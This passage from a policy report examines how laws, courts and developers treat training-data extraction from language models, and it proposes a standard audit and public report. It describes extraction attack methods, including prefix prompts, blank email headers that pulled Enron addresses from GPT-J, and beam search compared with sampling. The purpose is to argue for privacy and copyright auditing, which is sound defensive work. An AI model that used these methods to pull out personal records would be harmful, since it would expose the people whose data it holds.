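These duties largely don't apply to the models most likely to leak private records. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few hospitals that fine-tune a model will use anywhere near that much, so the law that matters for them is the GDPR.

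### American guidance and state laws

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the clearest guidance to run an extraction test. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) suggests that organisations red-team their models to check whether the models output samples of training data or reveal personal, confidential or copyrighted information. It also suggests testing for membership inference. The profile is voluntary and doesn't specify how many passages to test or what extraction rate would be acceptable.

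California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is binding but does not cover a chatbot that recites patients' telephone numbers. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

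New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar model and take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require them. Because the law targets the same kind of catastrophe, the auditors are unlikely to test whether a model leaks addresses.

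Since 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". As in Europe, successfully extracting personal information from a model would be direct evidence that it meets that description, but the law doesn't require developers to look for it.

### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

In copyright cases, extraction can help show that a model contains a copy of a work. If the model does, the developer may infringe copyright by making or distributing it, even if no user sees the text. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about this.

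In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court ruled out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity. It held that the models contained copies, even though the lyrics were spread over the weights as numerical values, and that the outputs also infringed copyright. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the decision as under appeal.

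A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about training, so the court had to decide whether Stability had imported an infringing copy into the UK. English law allows an infringing copy to be intangible, but in the court's view it must at some point have contained the work. The court found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored the photographs. In December 2025 it gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

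The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different laws, kinds of model and evidence. The Munich court had evidence of near-exact lyrics. A London court that saw a model reproduce a particular photograph on request would have a harder case. Researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, but those images don't show that the model had memorised any of Getty's.

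### Lemley and Cooper's argument

American courts haven't yet decided whether a model can be a copy. The US Copyright Office thinks that anything a model's weights contain is a copy, because the weights are stored in a stable form. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper note that the Office cited no case for this, and predict that courts will instead ask how easily someone can extract the work.

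Legally, a copy is an object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. It doesn't have to look like the original, and a compressed photograph is still a copy even though some detail is gone. Microsoft Word doesn't contain *Hamlet*, because the user would have to supply the text.

They apply this to three groups of works:

- **Easy to extract.** The main example is the first Harry Potter novel, which the right search method gets out of Llama 3.1 70B every time. A court would probably say that the model contains a copy.
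- **Apparently impossible to extract.** Thousands of attempts don't produce any significant part of *Sandman Slim*. In any meaningful legal sense, the model probably contains no copy.
- **Possible with a lot of effort.** The text appears once in perhaps a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper think that this probably isn't a copy. The other 999 outputs weren't sitting in the model beforehand, so it seems odd to say that the one infringing output was.

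The third group is the weak point of the argument, as Lemley and Cooper partly acknowledge. Each of the other 999 outputs may be far less probable than the memorised text. If so, a search for the most probable continuation could find the memorised text every time. The same passage would then be hard to extract by sampling but easy by beam search, and a court would have to choose between two experts who had both measured correctly. A better attack could also change the answer.

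If a model contains a copy, anyone who duplicates the weights makes another. Developers that publish weights would therefore face greater liability than those that keep them private, which Lemley and Cooper think makes little sense as policy. Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, and the *New York Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

Developers would still have defences. A court might treat a copy as too trivial to matter if users can't practically extract it from the product, although this would extend existing law. It might also find fair use, as two American district courts have done for training language models. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, but the argument doesn't simply favour them, since it implies that Meta distributes copies of Harry Potter with Llama. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on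 what models output.

Both sides in a New York lawsuit already rely on such measurements. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated the publishers' text word for word, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates in the conversations, but in more than 250 million deliberate attempts, they extracted parts of up to 2.6% of the works in the case.

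The two figures are consistent. The conversations show how often ordinary users receive copied text, and at that rate a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 examples. The deliberate attempts are better evidence of what the models have memorised, but some used models that the public couldn't reach, and those attempts don't show what a customer could have obtained.

### Who has to test what

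The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Text | Who it applies to | What they have to test or show | Legal force | Does it mention extracting or reproducing training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone who trains or uses a model that holds personal data | That they comply, with records to prove it | Binding | No, but a claim of anonymity is hard to support without a test |
| EDPB opinion | Developers that claim a model is anonymous | Resistance to known attacks | Guidance to regulators | Yes |
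| CNIL guidance | Developers that train on personal data; providers that claim the GDPR doesn't cover their product | Attack tests in most cases for models, and in all cases for such products | Guidance | Yes |
| Member states' position on the GDPR | Developers with leftover sensitive data they can't delete | That the data stays out of outputs | Proposal | Only by implication |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Records of testing; a copyright policy | Binding | No |
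| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | Binding | No |
| Code of Practice, copyright chapter | Companies that sign it | Safeguards against infringing outputs | Voluntary | It covers reproduction in outputs but requires no measurement |
| NIST profile | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Red-teaming for training data in outputs | Voluntary | Yes |
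| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Large frontier developers | How they manage catastrophic risks | Binding; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | No |
| California privacy law | Businesses it covers | No specific test | Binding | It covers AI systems that can output personal information |
| Munich and London rulings | The parties to each case | No duty to test | Munich under appeal; permission to appeal granted in London | Extraction served as evidence in Munich |

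## What developers publish, and whether every release should be audited

None of the binding laws in that table requires developers to publish how much training data their models reproduce, so outsiders know only what companies choose to report. Google reported more than most when it released its Gemma 3 models in 2025, but its report on their successors omits the subject.

### Google's results for Gemma 3

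Google tested Gemma 3 much as it later tested VaultGemma, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes from across the training data. It counted exact matches and approximate ones, which could differ from the original by up to 10%, or about five edits.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that all four models memorised much less than Google's earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, memorised the least, and the other three memorised similar amounts. Approximate matches to training data were about 24 times as common as exact ones. A program that looks for personal information found none in the memorised outputs.

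If Google had counted only exact matches, it would have missed nearly all the copying it found. The ratio is also surprisingly high, since the rate rose less than threefold when Cooper and colleagues allowed five edits in their greedy test of OLMo 2. Google doesn't explain its figure. Its filtering may have removed exact duplicates and left edited ones, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

The finding about personal information covers less than it seems to, because Google searched only the outputs it had already classed as memorised. Suppose one passage in 10,000 was memorised (a made-up rate, because Google shows the real rates only in a chart). A sample of a million passages would leave 100 outputs to search. In the Pile, about one random 50-token suffix in 600 contains an email address. If Google's data were similar, there would be about an 85% chance that none of the 100 outputs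 contained one. The search would also miss an address that the model reproduced correctly in the middle of otherwise different text.

Even so, few developers have published this much. Google lists seven earlier reports with memorisation tests, going back to 2022. Six are its own, and the other is Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3.

### Less to read about newer models

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no section on memorisation and gives no extraction rate. Google DeepMind writes that it filtered the training data to remove certain personal information and to reduce the risk of "recitation", but doesn't measure whether the filtering worked. For Gemma 3, Google listed personal details that could lead to harm, such as social security numbers, among the outputs its safety policies aimed to prevent, but the equivalent list for Gemma 4 omits them.

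Google DeepMind also encourages companies that build on Gemma 4 to use privacy-preserving techniques. A hospital that fine-tunes the model can use them to protect its own records, but it can't properly test for leaks of Google's training data because it doesn't have that data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points that the company considers most important for the model's safety, on subjects such as hacking, jailbreaks and the monitoring of the model's reasoning. None concerns training-data extraction, but OpenAI does write that it filtered the training data, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic's summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, lists tests of cybersecurity skills, alignment and the model's welfare, among others, but no extraction test. These lists show what each company emphasizes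 and may omit smaller tests.

A company may also run a test without publishing the result. In an overview of its privacy work, OpenAI (2025) states that internal and external experts test its models for privacy risks, and that it trains the models to repeat less of their training data. OpenAI could hardly know whether that training works without measuring extraction, so it probably has results, but the overview gives none. Google measured memorisation in several earlier generations and may well have done so for Gemma 4. Unpublished results don't help a hospital choose between models.

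Transparency ratings don't reliably show whether a developer has tested for training-data extraction. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on what they disclose, gave OpenAI credit for evaluating the risks of its o3 model, based on published results for risks such as disallowed content and jailbreaks. The centre's sample answer for that question includes revealing personal information, but it measures the risk by how often harmful requests succeed, so a developer could earn the point without comparing any output with its training data.

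The EU's mandatory summaries of training data don't help much either. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data. *Gemma 4* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gives Google's summary a C. Where the template calls for a list of large public datasets, Google answered that they cover sectors such as education, government, law and research, which is too vague to build an extraction test from. AIAL scored that part 7% for transparency.

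### Why the developer should run the test

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) shows that an attack can be easy, but that checking its results depends heavily on having the training data. Researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a blank email header 5,000 times. Averaged over three runs, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers could count these addresses because they could search the emails. Otherwise, they couldn't have told which addresses came from the training data, since a model asked to continue "please send an email to" nearly always produces something that looks like an address.

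For most commercial models, only the developer can do this check. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic treats the public datasets behind Claude 4, its licensed sources and the amount of data as proprietary. Anthropic may have good commercial reasons for this, but without that information nobody else can run a full audit.

The timing of an audit also matters. Google released Gemma 4 under a licence that lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute it, so a leak discovered after release would remain in other people's copies.

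A basic extraction test is cheap. Maricato's main experiments in *Leak It* took less than 50 hours on single, ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), which comes to under $50 at an assumed $1 an hour. Maricato also found that a 16-token prefix was enough and that changing the sampling settings made little difference, so a first test doesn't need much tuning. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters. A model a hundred times larger might need a hundred times the computing, but 5,000 GPU-hours is still little for a company that can train such a model. The engineers' time would probably cost more than the computing.

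Testers can run this kind of test without an index of the training data, because they already know which identifier follows each prefix. Tracing copied text to any document in the collection requires an index and takes far more computation. Barmina and colleagues' index of Dolma 3 took at least 60,000 processor-hours.

Indexing is getting faster. *Cascade* (Khan, 2026) describes software that indexed 238 billion tokens in 37 minutes on one GPU server. If the time grew in proportion, the same server could index 6 trillion tokens, about the size of Dolma 3, in roughly 16 hours. Because its memory is limited, it would have to split the collection into about 15 pieces, and every search would have to cover all of them. The developer would also need a new index for each new dataset.

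Indexing the training data takes much less computing than training the model. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 6,144 chips at once, so ten hours of that training used about as many chip-hours as the Dolma 3 index used processor-hours. A large developer can afford to build an index, but a university or a small company may have to do without one.

### Are leaks too rare to matter?

The fullest sceptical argument is in ICLE's *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank. It goes roughly as follows:

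1. Models rarely reproduce training text, and what they do reproduce is mostly repeated or predictable.
2. Getting more out of them usually takes contrived prompts, such as the exact opening of a training passage.
3. Personal details in a reply may be a guess, an invention or the result of a web search.
4. American privacy law generally punishes the disclosure or misuse of information, and not the presence of statistical patterns in a model's weights.
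5. Rules that treat a model as a database of personal records would therefore hold back useful products for little gain in privacy.

The third step is right, which is why an audit needs controls. There is also good evidence that ordinary users seldom receive copied text. OpenAI's expert in the New York copyright case found the publishers' words in only 24 of 20 million conversations. But that search was for news articles, and nobody has published a comparable count for private telephone numbers.

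ICLE's own figures are less convincing. It puts the extraction rate in the GPT-2 study at about 0.1%, by dividing the number of confirmed passages by all 600,000 samples. But Carlini and colleagues checked only 1,800 samples, which they picked as likely to contain memorised text, so the study can't support an overall rate.

ICLE also cites rates of 1% to 4% from Meta's and Google's reports and describes them as low. But if the test passages are a random sample of the training data, a 1% rate corresponds to 10 billion tokens in a trillion-token dataset. An attacker doesn't always need a contrived prompt either. A blank email header was enough for GPT-J, and OLMo 3 copied long passages with no prompt, although most were code.

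The legal part of the argument is strongest for federal law. It is hard to reconcile with California's recognition that AI systems can contain personal information if they can output it. More importantly, the argument is about whether weights count as personal data, and it is not a reason for a company to skip an audit. If liability depends on disclosure, the company needs to know what its model discloses. ICLE accepts that a hospital could violate HIPAA, the US health privacy law, by using a model that reveals patients' information.

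### Public data, lawsuits and false comfort

Much of what a model can leak is already on the web, where a search engine would find it faster, so extracting a shop's telephone number adds almost no harm. But GPT-2 could still reproduce passages after their original pages had changed or disappeared, and the reasoning doesn't apply to private data such as a hospital's records. This difference is a reason to report public and private data separately, and to worry less about the public data unless copyright is at stake.

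The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer, because a developer that publishes an extraction rate for novels gives novelists some of the evidence they would need to sue. Google seems aware of the risk, since it adds a footnote to its Gemma 3 results denying any suggestion that a model "contains" a copy of its training data. Withholding results offers limited protection, because the publishers in New York ran more than 250 million extraction attempts themselves. But those attempts were expensive, and an author without a large law firm could not repeat them.

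As long as publication is voluntary, the companies that test most carefully take the greatest legal risk. Requiring every company to publish would remove that disadvantage, though it might also tempt companies to choose weak tests. Companies could give the full results to a regulator or an independent auditor and publish a shorter version. Plaintiffs might still get the full results through the courts, and some people would say they should.

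A passed test can also mislead if it uses only random passages, as Google's test of VaultGemma did. A standard test would be even more misleading if developers knew the passages in advance, because they could remove or filter just those. The auditor should therefore choose the passages after the developer has finalized the model. Planted canaries can show whether the test can find anything. Neither step protects against an attack that nobody has thought of, so the published result has to state which attacks the testers tried.

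### Privacy harm outside memorisation

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers focus too much on training-data leaks. They also describe companies exposing the user chats they store and AI agents passing on private files. A model can also infer something private, such as where someone took a photograph, or gather scattered public facts about a person.

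Their two examples are persuasive because an extraction audit would not have caught either problem. ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a hidden comment on a web page, and people use pet names as answers to password-recovery questions. More than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became public through shared links.

Mireshghallah and Li also examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. They found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for chats, and under 8% with agents, inference and fact-gathering. The 92% combines two subjects, so it doesn't show how much attention memorisation gets alone, and a count of papers doesn't measure how much harm each problem causes. Still, a company with one privacy specialist and a new AI agent to release would probably do better to spend most of that person's time on the agent.

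That is a reason to keep the audit short rather than drop it. Mireshghallah and Li report that Anthropic began training on consumers' chats in September 2025 unless users opted out, and that OpenAI was already doing the same with its free and Plus accounts. This strengthens the case for an audit, because people tell chatbots things they would never put on a website. OpenAI states that it separates the chats from users' accounts and filters out identifying details before training. Testing whether filtered chats can be extracted from the model would help show how well the filter works.

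### How much testing each release needs

Every release that changes the weights should have at least a basic extraction test. The French regulator's approach, in principle, is to test only models with warning signs. This would avoid testing some low-risk models, but developers are poor at using a model's size or training method to predict leakage, and deciding whether a release is exempt could take more work than testing it.

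The amount of testing can still vary a great deal:

| Release | Minimum test |
|---|---|
| New base model | Random passages, heavily repeated passages and identifiers from the pre-training data |
| Model fine-tuned on private records | Every identifier in the records if practical, with controls and results by number of copies |
| Model fine-tuned on public text | A few hundred identifiers and the most repeated passages |
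| Compressed copy with no new training | A repeat of the original test on the compressed file |
| Same weights with a new filter or search tool | Tests of the product only |

The second row applies to Tarnfield Clinic. Its software company can run the test in the first row only if it also trained the base model. Otherwise, it has to rely on whatever the base model's developer has published.

### A minimum public report

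The next table lists what a reader needs to interpret an extraction result, and its last column compares this list with the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. The comparison shows that a developer could fill many of the gaps with a few more lines of text.

| Field | What the developer should publish | Google's account of Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, stage of training and any compression | Four sizes, but no stage of training |
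| Data | Sources and training stages that the test covered or left out | Text from across the sources, with no list |
| Sample | Number of passages and how the testers chose them | "A large portion" of the data, with no number |
| Prompts | Prefix length, sampling settings and attempts per passage | 50 tokens, with a reference to the Gemma 2 report for the method |
| Match rule | Separate rules for exact copies, near copies and identifiers | Exact copies and copies within 10% |
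| Controls | Hits on unseen text and the share of canaries found | None |
| Results | Hits and total for each type of data and number of copies, with a margin of error | A chart of overall rates for each model |
| Private details | Number of identifiers tested and number extracted | No personal information in memorised outputs, but no test of chosen identifiers |
| Worst cases | Highest leakage for any one person or work, without naming private individuals | None |
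| Attacker | Access and number of queries that the result assumes | None |
| Repairs | What leaked, what the developer changed and the result of the retest | Filtering of the training data, with no comparison before and after |
| Checking | Who ran the test and who outside the company could verify it | No outside check |

The results field needs the counts behind each percentage and a confidence interval. In *Leak It*, for example, Maricato gives the counts behind the 16.6% leak rate and a 95% confidence interval from 13.6% to 20.1%. These show how large the test was and how far the true rate might be from the measured one. If a developer reports that no telephone numbers leaked, the reader needs to know how many it tested.

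The developer can't publish the test passages if they contain private data. It can instead publish a checksum of the file that lists them, which is a short code that would change if anybody altered the file. It can also give the file and the model to an outside auditor, who can repeat a random part of the test and confirm that the developer didn't drop the passages that leaked.
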